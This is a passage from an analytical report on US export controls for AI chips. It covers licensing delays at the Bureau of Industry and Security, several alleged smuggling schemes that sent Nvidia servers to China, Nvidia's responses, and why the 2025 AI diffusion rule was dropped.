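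Peters told Congress that the legal maximum for fines is also too low. ECRA limits a civil penalty to about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, and he contrasted this with about $1.2 million per violation under the rules for arms exports. A higher fixed amount would make little difference for AI servers. A few servers with eight H100s each can cost more than $600,000, and twice the value of such a sale already exceeds $1.2 million. The existing maximum is large enough to ruin a small intermediary if BIS can identify the company.

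### How long does a license take?

Exporters mostly agree that licensing has become slower, but the available figures measure different things. BIS publishes an average time for all the applications it processes. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group for chip companies, collected its members' waiting times for exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain. Bloomberg reported the result in April 2026 in an article that Transport Topics also published, under the title *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

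Two surveys asked companies directly. One is CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from early 2026. The other is a July survey by the US-China Business Council, whose members do business in China. Zheng cites it in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*.

| Source | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, fiscal 2023 | all processed applications | 38 days on average |
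| BIS, 2024 | all processed applications | 60 days on average |
| BIS, 2025 | about 30,500 processed applications | 62 days on average |
| Semiconductor Industry Association, first half of 2025 | members' chip exports to allies | 76 days on average |
| CSIS, early 2026 | 31 companies, mostly large chip and technology firms | 56 percent reported averages above 180 days |
| US-China Business Council, July 2026 | 31 companies | 66 percent had licenses pending for three months or more |

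BIS's series covers the most applications, but it omits those still waiting for a decision. An agency that decided 90 applications in 30 days each and left ten others untouched for a year could truthfully report an average of 30 days. The 62-day figure, which BIS notes is well below the 90-day limit, therefore does not show that BIS met the limit in most difficult cases, or even tried to.

According to BIS's figures, most of the increase since 2023 came before the present administration took office. The average rose by 22 days between 2023 and 2024, and by only two more in 2025. The comparison is not exact, because the 2023 figure covers a fiscal year and the other two cover calendar years. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren was still asking BIS for its 2024 annual report, which would help outsiders check that year's figure.

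The chip industry's 76-day figure is also less typical than it looks. A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that chips bound for allied countries need a license only if they could be used in missiles or if the buyer is on a US blacklist. Such applications may deserve extra care, but the delays are still awkward for BIS to defend as routine, because the administration says it wants to sell more American chips to allies.

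The CSIS survey received very few answers. Its percentages on waiting times are consistent with 27 replies, which would make 56 percent equal to 15 companies. Trade associations distributed the questionnaire, and CSIS acknowledges that companies with bad experiences were more likely to reply. The survey also gives a company that files two applications the same weight as one that files hundreds. It is good evidence that some large exporters wait more than six months, but it doesn't reliably measure how common such waits are.

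The US-China Business Council's survey has the same weakness, and some companies may have answered both surveys. But it covered pending licenses, which BIS's average leaves out. Thirty-one percent of companies had a license application that had been pending for one to two years. Most respondents said comparable applications used to take one to three months.

The results are compatible because most applications are fairly simple and take weeks, while a smaller group, many of them for China, can wait for a year or more. Lawyers also see a slowdown, with Timura and Toussaint (2026) writing in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that processing times had reached their highest level in more than 30 years.

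BIS also decided about 20 percent fewer applications in 2025 than in fiscal 2023. People familiar with the data told Bloomberg that the number processed fell by about 25 percent from 2024 to 2025, while the person familiar with BIS's operations said that companies had filed 15 percent fewer. If both are right, the drop in filings explains much of the fall but not all of it. For example, an office that received and decided 100 applications in 2024 would have received 85 and decided 75 in 2025, adding ten to the queue. BIS also lost time to a 43-day government shutdown.

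### Who left, and who now decides

BIS has lost many of the people who handle license applications. By April 2026, nearly a fifth of the 218 people in its Export Administration unit had left, according to Bloomberg's review of online profiles and interviews. They included at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licenses. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025. BIS's total staff had fallen by 101, or 19 percent, since 2024, according to federal personnel data.

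The person familiar with BIS's operations said that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked. That may be true of some, but BIS still lost their experience. Companies told CSIS that BIS took a long time to assign anyone to applications, and that officers lacked technical knowledge of semiconductors.

The remaining staff have less authority. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler had insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, and that he had a computer system for doing so. His predecessors rarely weighed in on individual applications, and the regulations give the under secretary a defined role only on appeal. When companies complained about delays, he reportedly told them to call him.

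BIS decides roughly 120 applications per working day. Spending three minutes on each would take Kessler about six hours, so he can examine only a fraction of them carefully. The arrangement could still be sensible if the system approved routine licenses automatically and held only a few for him. But if officers have to wait for his clearance, hiring more officers will not make that step faster.

Soon after the administration took office, BIS also told licensing officers to suspend all processing. According to Bloomberg, the pause was still in effect in March 2025 and lasted months. People who attended a staff meeting in February 2026 said that Kessler denied there was any pause in licensing, which drew groans. The person familiar with BIS's operations disputed their account of the meeting and denied that closer control by senior officials had caused a backlog.

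### Was the old system a rubber stamp?

The administration replies that licenses used to be too easy to get. A White House spokesman told Bloomberg that the days of "lackadaisically rubberstamping decisions" were over. According to BIS's annual report, the agency granted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List under President Biden, mostly for Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, compared with 16 in the last nine months of 2025.

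The change is real even after allowing for the different periods. The Biden total averages more than 500 a year, and the later one about 21. This does not necessarily show that officials had been careless. Wolf advises looking first at the licensing policy, which an administration can change if it dislikes the results, as this one did.

The comparison also does little to explain the delays. Licenses for listed companies made up about one or two percent of BIS's workload, and refusing them would not necessarily slow an application to send chips to Canada. A rise in denials would be useful evidence that closer review of ordinary applications had prevented harmful exports, but BIS's report for 2025 does not include approval or denial rates.

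### Shortage or choice?

The stage at which an application gets stuck helps show whether BIS is short of staff or has decided to wait. If an application sits unassigned for weeks, BIS probably has too few officers. Hiring more would not help when officers have finished their work and the application is awaiting approval from above. Companies in the CSIS survey described both problems. Several said that applications for China seemed to be held at the final stage until BIS's leadership gave policy guidance.

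The waiting times also suggest that the agency lacks capacity. Companies for which China was a primary market reported a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 for the rest. The second group had only seven members, so the gap is uncertain, and applications for China can be harder to decide. But a policy of holding back licenses for China would not explain why companies that mainly sell elsewhere also wait more than 90 days.

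Nazak Nikakhtar, who carried out the under secretary's duties during Trump's first term, praised Kessler and attributed the current caution to politics, telling Bloomberg that "massive geopolitical issues" were framing the whole relationship with China. A government may have good reasons to delay licenses during trade talks, but it could still tell applicants that it is doing so, as CSIS recommended. Applicants would then not have to hire law firms to find out.

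Some of BIS's other choices have little to do with money. The US-China Business Council reports that BIS has stopped most meetings of the technical committees through which companies advise it on its rules, although the meetings cost little. GAO found that BIS had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016, which BIS officials blamed on unpredictable budgets, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). GAO also recommended that BIS give the other departments that review licenses all the relevant information and consult them before changing license conditions, and the Commerce Department agreed.

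The Entity List is the clearest case of a policy choice. BIS added 465 entries in 2023 and none between October 9, 2025 and late July 2026, according to Warren's letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She cited a Reuters report that the administration had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. More agents would not have changed that decision. The pause also makes enforcement harder, because a listing lets every exporter learn about a buyer at once, and without it each has to discover the problem alone.

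The evidence of a shortage is stronger in enforcement, where BIS's agents have at least twice as many cases as their counterparts elsewhere. In licensing, staff losses and decisions by senior officials have reinforced each other since 2025, and the published figures do not show exactly how much each contributed. Neither explains the earlier rise from 38 days to 60, most of which happened before the departures and before Kessler took over.

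Money alone would take time to help, even with enforcement. Judging by the personnel figures, BIS had about 430 employees in the spring of 2026, and it hoped to add 100 by July. Filling the 1,077 positions in the 2027 request would more than double the staff, and many of the people who might have trained the new hires have already left.

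## How did restricted chips reach China?

The smuggling cases that have reached US courts mostly began with an ordinary sale. A buyer ordered chips or servers from an established seller, gave a false account of who would use them, and sent them on to China through other warehouses or countries. Three prosecutions supply most of the public detail:

| | Southern Texas | Central Florida | New York |
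|---|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2024 to May 2025 | September 2023 to November 2025 | 2024 to 2025 |
| Alleged value | at least $160 million, including attempted exports | no total given; $3.89 million in payments from China | $2.5 billion in servers bought; at least $510 million diverted within a few weeks |
| Route | from US warehouses through Singapore or Canada | through Malaysia and Thailand | through Taiwan and Southeast Asia |
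| Status | one man and his company pleaded guilty; two men pleaded not guilty | agents arrested four people in November 2025 | one guilty plea; one defendant awaiting trial; two at large |

Apart from the guilty pleas, these are allegations that a jury has yet to test.

### Texas: a sale inside the United States

Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. A prosecutor called it the first conviction in an AI diversion case. The pleas came ten days after fiscal 2025 ended, which helps explain why BIS's list of convictions for that year includes none involving AI chips.

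The Wire China reconstructed the scheme from court documents. In October 2024 Hsu bought 60 circuit boards, each able to hold eight Nvidia chips, from the computer maker Lenovo for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A sale between two American companies is not an export, so Lenovo needed no license and BIS had nothing to review. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina, took them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

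Hsu's second order was for 2,400 chips, supposedly for an AI company in Thailand. BIS agents detained the first batch in Atlanta in February 2025. The group then turned to warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand. The shipping papers listed the chips as ordinary computer parts.

In May someone told agents about pallets of chips in a New Jersey warehouse. BIS sent in an undercover agent and quietly removed the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them and paid a $1 million ransom into a government account.

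The main failure was in Lenovo's check on its customer. The US attorney said Hao Global was a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources" (KEDT, 2025), and more than $50 million of its funding came from China. Lenovo replied that this was a standard domestic sale to a customer that had falsified its identity and paperwork. The court documents do not suggest that Lenovo took part. But a $160 million hardware order from a company with almost no assets closely resembles the red flags in BIS's guidance, and asking for audited accounts might have exposed the company.

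The $160 million overstates what reached China, since it includes attempted exports. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

### Florida: a real estate company that sold no real estate

The Florida defendants allegedly bought chips through a Tampa company called Janford Realtor, which had never been involved in a real estate transaction. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the group sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

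A seller who looked up Janford might have wondered why a realtor needed data-center chips. But prosecutors allege that one supplier, the owner of an Alabama electronics company, was part of the conspiracy, in which case the person responsible for checking the buyer wanted the check to fail. The announcement does not explain how investigators discovered the scheme.

### New York: servers that were not there

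The New York case is much larger, and two of the original defendants worked for Supermicro, the American company that made the servers. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder and board member, and Ruei-Tsang Chang managed the Taiwan office. Prosecutors charged them in March 2026 along with a broker, Ting-Wei Sun.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro shipped many of them from the United States to its facilities in Taiwan, and then to that company. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. False documents led Supermicro's compliance staff to believe that the Southeast Asian company was the final user.

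In August 2025, Supermicro sent compliance auditors who recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say these were non-working dummies standing in for machines that had already gone to China. In December, the day before a Commerce Department inspection, cameras recorded Sun and others moving serial-number stickers between units.

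The checks failed at least twice. Supermicro's staff relied on paperwork that senior colleagues had allegedly helped to falsify, and its auditors counted machines without checking that they worked. The Justice Department has not said what first led investigators to the scheme, or whether the December inspection exposed the dummy machines.

*Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Sun must testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which told Fox News that the alleged conduct violated its policies. The company put the two employees on leave and dropped the contractor.

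Newer cases follow similar routes. In October 2026, agents arrested a California technology executive over $300 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips had entered China.

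### What officials have established about Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. It has drawn more attention than any of the defendants above, but no court has found that it diverted chips.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) summarized a timeline that the Commerce and Justice Departments published in November 2026. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after identifying possible diversion, and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents carried out an on-site check in Singapore with local officers. The Justice Department then took the lead.

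Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3, 2026, that the company first became suspicious during a site visit, when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff inspect servers that were still in their boxes, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). The refusal justifies suspicion but does not show where any chips went.

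Five days later, prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the New York case and accused the defendants of diverting servers to China partly "on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao allegedly paid for servers, arranged their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. Prosecutors also say that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military and that one of Shao's companies develops parts for missile and radar systems, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

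The three defendants are individuals, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Shao is a fugitive, so a court may not test the claims about him soon. The March announcement did not name the Southeast Asian company that bought $2.5 billion of servers, so that figure may not describe Megaspeed's purchases.

Singapore's police said they had found no offense but were still investigating, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). This does not clear Megaspeed of the American allegations, because a sale can break US export rules without breaking Singapore's law.

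BIS's response is puzzling. As of November 10, 2026, Commerce had still not added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). Nvidia had stopped selling to the company 17 months earlier, but other sellers get no warning from a company's private list. The likelier reason is the general pause in new listings, although officials have not said so. Investigators sometimes leave a suspect off the list to avoid alerting it, but BIS agents had already visited Megaspeed in June 2025.

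### How many chips?

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, and the published figures measure different things.

The best-known estimate comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied heavily on press reports about smugglers, and the range is wide mostly because they had to judge how much activity reporters had missed.

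The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in about three months. It drew on sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals.

Prosecutors count only what they think they can prove, and their totals include goods that did not reach China. In the New York case, one company bought $2.5 billion worth of goods, and prosecutors say $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

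A rough conversion into chips makes the figures easier to compare. Suppose that a server with eight chips costs between $300,000 and $500,000:

| Figure | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|
| Texas: $160 million in orders | 7,000 (from court documents) |
| New York: $510 million diverted | 8,000 to 14,000 |
| New York: $2.5 billion bought | 40,000 to 67,000 |
| Financial Times: $1 billion in three months | 16,000 to 27,000 |
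| Grunewald and Fist: all of 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |

A year of smuggling at the Financial Times' rate would come to between 64,000 and 107,000 chips. That is below Grunewald and Fist's median but well inside their range, so the estimates are more compatible than they first appear. The New York case, if proved, makes the bottom of their range hard to believe for 2025. It is weaker evidence about 2024, because prosecutors have not broken down the $2.5 billion by year.

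The alleged purchases were also large compared with legal trade. Over two years, this one company allegedly spent slightly more on servers than Nvidia's $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

Lennart Heim, an independent analyst, told The Wire China that schemes the size of the Texas one could not supply the clusters of 100,000 or more chips needed to develop leading models, but that a few thousand chips could matter to research institutes or military users. Nvidia replied that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military. Reuters reported in early 2026, citing an unnamed senior US official, that a larger Chinese developer, DeepSeek, may have trained a model on Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips.

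### Nvidia's denials

For years Nvidia denied that smuggling was a serious problem. In May 2025 Huang told reporters in Taipei there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. He said that the newest systems weighed nearly two tons and that customers policed themselves because they wanted to keep buying.

The timing of Huang's remarks looks bad in hindsight. BIS had detained Hsu's chips in Atlanta three months earlier. The month Huang spoke, BIS was removing more from New Jersey, and Commerce asked Nvidia for the Megaspeed records. Prosecutors say $510 million worth of servers had gone to China in the weeks before his remarks.

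Nvidia may have known little of this. BIS kept the New Jersey seizure secret, and the New York defendants allegedly deceived Supermicro, which was closer to the buyer than Nvidia. Reports of Huang's Senate testimony also leave unclear what he knew about Megaspeed at the time. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) can be read as saying that he learned of the government's investigation in 2024, while The Straits Times reported that he first learned of possible diversion in 2025. If the earlier date is right, his statement in Taipei is much harder to defend.

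Even on the more charitable reading, the lack of evidence meant little, because Nvidia would not normally see where a finished machine ended up. The systems' weight was no obstacle to smuggling either, because freight companies move heavy equipment every day.

Nvidia's later statements are harder to excuse. In December 2025, a report claimed that smugglers had built data centers abroad for inspectors to see, then dismantled them and shipped the equipment to China. Nvidia said it had seen no substantiation and called the idea farfetched, although it promised to pursue any tips. By then Supermicro's auditors had allegedly counted 2,107 dummy servers, and Sun was about to prepare some for the Commerce Department. That deception was much like the one Nvidia called farfetched, though it involved a warehouse of dummy servers rather than a fake data center.

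An Nvidia spokesperson also told The Wire China that building data centers from smuggled products was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", because Nvidia would not support or repair them. But buyers allegedly took half a billion dollars' worth of servers within weeks, which suggests that they disagreed.

In his Senate testimony, Huang dropped the denial and said with regret that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Prosecutors have not accused the company of a crime.

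### After the first sale

Enforcement officials have complained for years that control weakens once goods leave the first seller, and the cases support that complaint. The seller can ask questions and refuse to ship before the sale, but afterwards the chips may pass through several companies that neither the seller nor BIS has heard of, each with its own paperwork.

Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that violators were using increasingly complex international networks. He wanted some of his new funding to go toward "better accountability of licensed trade abroad". That would help, but a program that tracked only licensed goods would have missed the exports in these three prosecutions, because none of them had licenses.

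The November 2026 rule deals with part of this problem. When the California servers left the country, American companies could generally send such equipment to Malaysia or Singapore without a license, so paperwork naming a customer there looked valid. Shipments to most buyers in those countries now require a license, so BIS can investigate the named buyer before the goods leave. Customs officers can also stop a shipment for lacking a license, without first proving that it is going to China.

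The rule does less to restrict buyers inside the United States. Hao Global and Janford were both American companies, and a domestic sale still needs no export license. Smugglers who describe chips as ordinary parts can also ignore the new requirement, as they did the old ones. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had bought advanced chips and then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to ANI's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Some of those deals may have been legal, which is partly why a group of senators asked Commerce in November to address the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

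Server makers and resellers matter at least as much as Nvidia here because they usually choose the customer. The three cases involved equipment from Lenovo, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Supermicro. Grunewald told The Wire China that Nvidia could do "perfect due diligence" and still fail to stop diversion if a server builder was careless. Stricter requirements for Nvidia alone would therefore leave a large gap.

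### What an inspector can see

BIS carried out 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025 for all controlled products in all countries, so it probably did not visit most sites that hold advanced chips.

Choosing sites carefully would make better use of those visits, but the New York case suggests that inspectors also need to do more than count boxes and read serial numbers, which confirms only that labels are present. To confirm that the chips are there, they have to open machines, switch some on and compare the hardware's output with the seller's records, which takes longer and requires technical skill. Advance notice also gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare, although an unannounced visit abroad may need the host government's cooperation.

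An inspection has little value if it comes too late. The Commerce inspection took place in December 2025, about seven months after the largest shipments that prosecutors describe. Technical tracking might shorten that delay if it can be made reliable.

Informants can reach places that inspectors never visit. The Texas investigators found the New Jersey warehouse after a tip, and Grunewald pointed to a bill in Congress that would reward people who report export violations. A warehouse worker or freight clerk who handles relabeled chips is much more likely to notice them than an officer responsible for several countries. But rewards would also attract weak tips, and BIS's agents already have more leads than they can follow.

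### Can a company police goods it no longer owns?

Huang told senators that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which add other companies' components and sell the machines to data centers or cloud providers. He said diversion probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

Nvidia has no legal power to search a warehouse in Malaysia, and a seller has no right to take back a server because it distrusts the owner. Small traders can also resell a few machines without anyone earlier in the supply chain noticing. Heim, who favors more diligence by sellers, said that some smuggling would always continue and that stopping all of it would not be worth the cost.

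The reply is much weaker for large repeat customers. A company that spends $2.5 billion on servers needs further deliveries, and its supplier can make them conditional on a proper inspection of the last batch. Nvidia had this leverage over Megaspeed and used it in June 2025. It is unclear how many chips Megaspeed had already received by then, and whether Nvidia would have acted if the government had not requested records the month before.

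## Why was the AI diffusion rule dropped before it took effect?

Smugglers could send chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand partly because American companies needed no license to sell advanced chips to most buyers there. To change that, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule required a license for advanced chips in every country. It took legal effect at once, but companies had until May 15 to comply. On May 13, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce it.

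### What the rule required

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sorted the world into three groups, which critics soon called tiers. The top group was the United States and 18 others: ten members of the European Union (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland), Norway, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A company based in one of these could buy chips for use there without a license after certifying that it would not pass them on to companies from elsewhere. The bottom group was China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, where BIS would still deny licenses by default.

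Buyers from the rest of the world could place small orders without a license, apply for a license under a national quota, or become an approved data center operator. BIS set all the limits in TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the national quota of 790,000,000 equals about 49,900 H100s.

| Limit | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
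| Licensed sales, per country, 2025 through 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Approved national operator, per country, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 319,900 |

Newer chips would have used up these limits faster, since a chip with twice the H100's TPP counts as two.

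For a small order, the exporter had to sell directly to the buyer, not through a distributor. It also had to collect a certificate that the buyer was within its annual limit, and notify BIS of any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. Exporters could use this exception immediately, and the customs notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* gave them a code for it. The Malaysian company's order for 800 H100s, described earlier, would have qualified.

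Larger orders needed a license. BIS would presume approval until the country reached its quota and deny applications after that. A government could get its quota doubled by giving Washington assurances about protecting the chips.

### Approved operators

Companies that wanted to build large data centers could apply to become "validated end users". Their chips did not count against the national quota.

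A company from the United States or one of the 18 favored countries could apply for universal status, which let it build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. It could put no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the favored group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. An American cloud company with computing power equal to a million H100s could have placed up to 250,000 outside the favored group, but no more than 70,000 in a single country such as Brazil.

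Companies from the middle group could apply for national status one country at a time, subject to the limits in the table. BIS set these limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

Both programs had demanding security conditions. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), a law firm's guide, lists requirements for cybersecurity, staff vetting, transport and disposal, and for counting the chips at each site twice a year. Applicants also had to show that they did not depend on Chinese chips or network equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set the data security standard at FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest for cloud services that handle unclassified data.

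### The control on model weights

The rule also covered model weights, the trained parameters needed to run a model. Exporting the weights of a closed model (one whose developer has not published them) would have required a license if training took at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS would have denied these licenses by default for companies based outside the favored countries. The rule exempted published weights, as well as closed models less capable than the best published one, since there would be little reason to steal those.

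The chip quotas and the weight threshold were reasonably consistent with each other. If an H100 runs at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, 50,000 of them would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days, while 1,700 would take almost five years. So a buyer relying on small orders had no realistic chance of training a controlled model, though a country that put its whole quota into one data center could have done so.

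### What BIS was trying to prevent

BIS worried about diversion and cited press reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without a general license requirement. Sales to those subsidiaries had needed a license since November 2023, but a seller that believed, or pretended to believe, that its customer was an ordinary Singaporean company had no reason to contact BIS. With a worldwide requirement, BIS would at least learn of large purchases before the chips shipped.

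It also wanted the biggest training clusters to stay in countries where it thought theft and misuse were less likely. Because that concern applied even to honest buyers, the rule limited chip quantities as well as requiring checks on customers.

BIS argued that the rule would not affect most trade. Small orders could continue, customers abroad could still use American models over the internet, and companies in the favored countries would see "minimal changes". It also claimed that publishing quotas for three years gave companies the predictability that ECRA calls for.

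The smuggling cases are a rough test of the approach. The Southeast Asian company in the New York case allegedly bought far more than the small-order limit allowed, so it would have needed licenses or approved status, with regular chip counts. Prosecutors say the most intense period of diversion ended in mid-May 2025, when the requirement was due to start.

Smaller schemes could have adapted to the rule. At the server prices used earlier, 1,700 H100s cost roughly $64 million to $106 million. Ten shell companies with no visible connection could have ordered 17,000 chips a year without a license. BIS would have received notices of the larger shipments, which would have given investigators initial leads. The Texas and Florida groups bought their chips inside the United States, where the rule did not require a license.

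### Was it too complicated?

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass" (Fortune, 2025). The Federal Register version is 41 pages, set in three columns of small type.

Much of the complexity affected only companies building large data centers, which can afford lawyers. But the text was unclear even on basic points. A German company that wanted chips for a data center in Warsaw seems to fit two licensing policies. Under one, BIS would presume approval because the company was German. Under the other, it would apply Poland's quota because the chips were going to Poland. BIS's introduction to the rule suggests that the location of the company's headquarters determines which policy applies, but the regulation itself does not settle the matter.

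The small-order exception had a similar problem. BIS's introduction defined the buyer as the company that owned the chips, while the regulation defined it as the ultimate parent. A group with five subsidiaries could order 8,500 H100s a year under the first definition but only 1,700 under the second. Lawyers would normally follow the regulation, but an exporter reading BIS's explanation could easily have used the wrong definition.

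Nvidia also exaggerated the rule's reach. In its statement, it praised the government for refraining from dictating the sale of "mainstream computers". But the rule let companies sell chips without a license almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries if the chips were not designed or marketed for data centers, so it hardly affected gaming computers.

### Could BIS have run it?

BIS estimated that the rule would add 800 filings, less than 3 percent of the roughly 30,500 license applications it processed in 2025. At BIS's standard figure of about half an hour per application, exporters would have spent some 400 hours on the paperwork.

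The number of filings is not as unreasonable as it looks, because a few companies buy most of the world's advanced chips and many of their purchases would have gone through an exception or an operator approval. The half hour is harder to justify, because it is a general estimate for submitting an application, and an operator seeking approval would have had to document its security, suppliers, ownership and dealings with China. BIS and three other departments would then have had to check all this, when BIS was already taking an average of 60 days to process licenses.

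The quotas would have been hard to administer too. BIS planned to publish how much of each country's quota it had licensed, but applicants had to submit a firm purchase order and licenses would generally last one year, so a company planning a data center several years ahead could not reserve a share. BIS also said that chips would stop counting against the quota if their owners lost, broke, moved or resold them. That is reasonable for measuring what a country has installed, but it would have let a missing chip make room for another. The twice-yearly counts were supposed to detect missing chips at approved sites.

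Microsoft's criticism was more selective than Nvidia's. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, urged the new administration to keep the security standards and drop the numerical limits. His proposal would have removed the part of the rule that was hardest to administer, but it would also have benefited Microsoft, which could meet the standards more easily than a new competitor could.

### Allies in the second tier

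The middle group included close American partners such as Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel, according to Fortune. BIS's list of top-group countries left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members and 19 of the United States' 31 NATO allies. The division was awkward because goods normally move freely within the EU, but sending a large number of chips from Germany to Poland would have required an American license. The European Commission objected on the day BIS announced the rule.

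The national quotas were also identical. *The Parting Blow*, a guide from another law firm, ArentFox Schiff, noted the "across-the-board allocation for every country". India has about 1.4 billion people and Iceland fewer than 400,000, yet each could receive the equivalent of about 49,900 H100s under license over three years.

BIS could reply that India was not really limited to 49,900, because American cloud companies could build there under universal status and each approved Indian company would have had a separate limit. This is a good answer on quantity, but it does not do much to ease the diplomatic problem. An Indian company would have had to satisfy American officials about its security and its suppliers, while a Belgian one could buy chips after signing a certificate. BIS explained in general terms how it chose the 18, citing their safeguards against diversion and their AI industries,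 but did not explain why Poland or Switzerland fell short.

This objection was probably the main reason the rule was dropped. When BIS announced that it would stop enforcement, it complained that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. President Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, where Nvidia announced a sale of 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, a state-backed Saudi company. Each of those chips counts as at least two H100s, so the order would have used more than 70 percent of Saudi Arabia's national quota.

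### Would buyers have turned to China?

The Semiconductor Industry Association warned of lasting damage from "ceding strategic markets to our competitors", in a statement quoted by TecEx, a company that handles technology shipments. Before BIS published the rule, Ken Glueck, an executive at the cloud provider Oracle, similarly predicted that it would hand business to Chinese cloud companies.

BIS never enforced the quotas, so nobody can directly test whether they would have caused American companies to lose sales to Chinese chip makers. The short-run risk was probably small, because buyers who could not get an H100 needed an alternative, and in early 2025 Chinese chip makers were struggling to supply their own country. Many sales would also have moved to other countries instead of disappearing. An American cloud company that had reached its 7 percent limit in Brazil could have built its next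 data center in Canada or Texas and bought the same chips from Nvidia.

Companies based in the middle group of countries had more to lose than Nvidia, as did countries that wanted data centers at home. The association's warning is more plausible over a longer period, for the reason Wolf gave about American parts. A quota that expired in 2027, with nothing announced for later years, would have encouraged buyers to look for substitutes.

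### How hasty was it?

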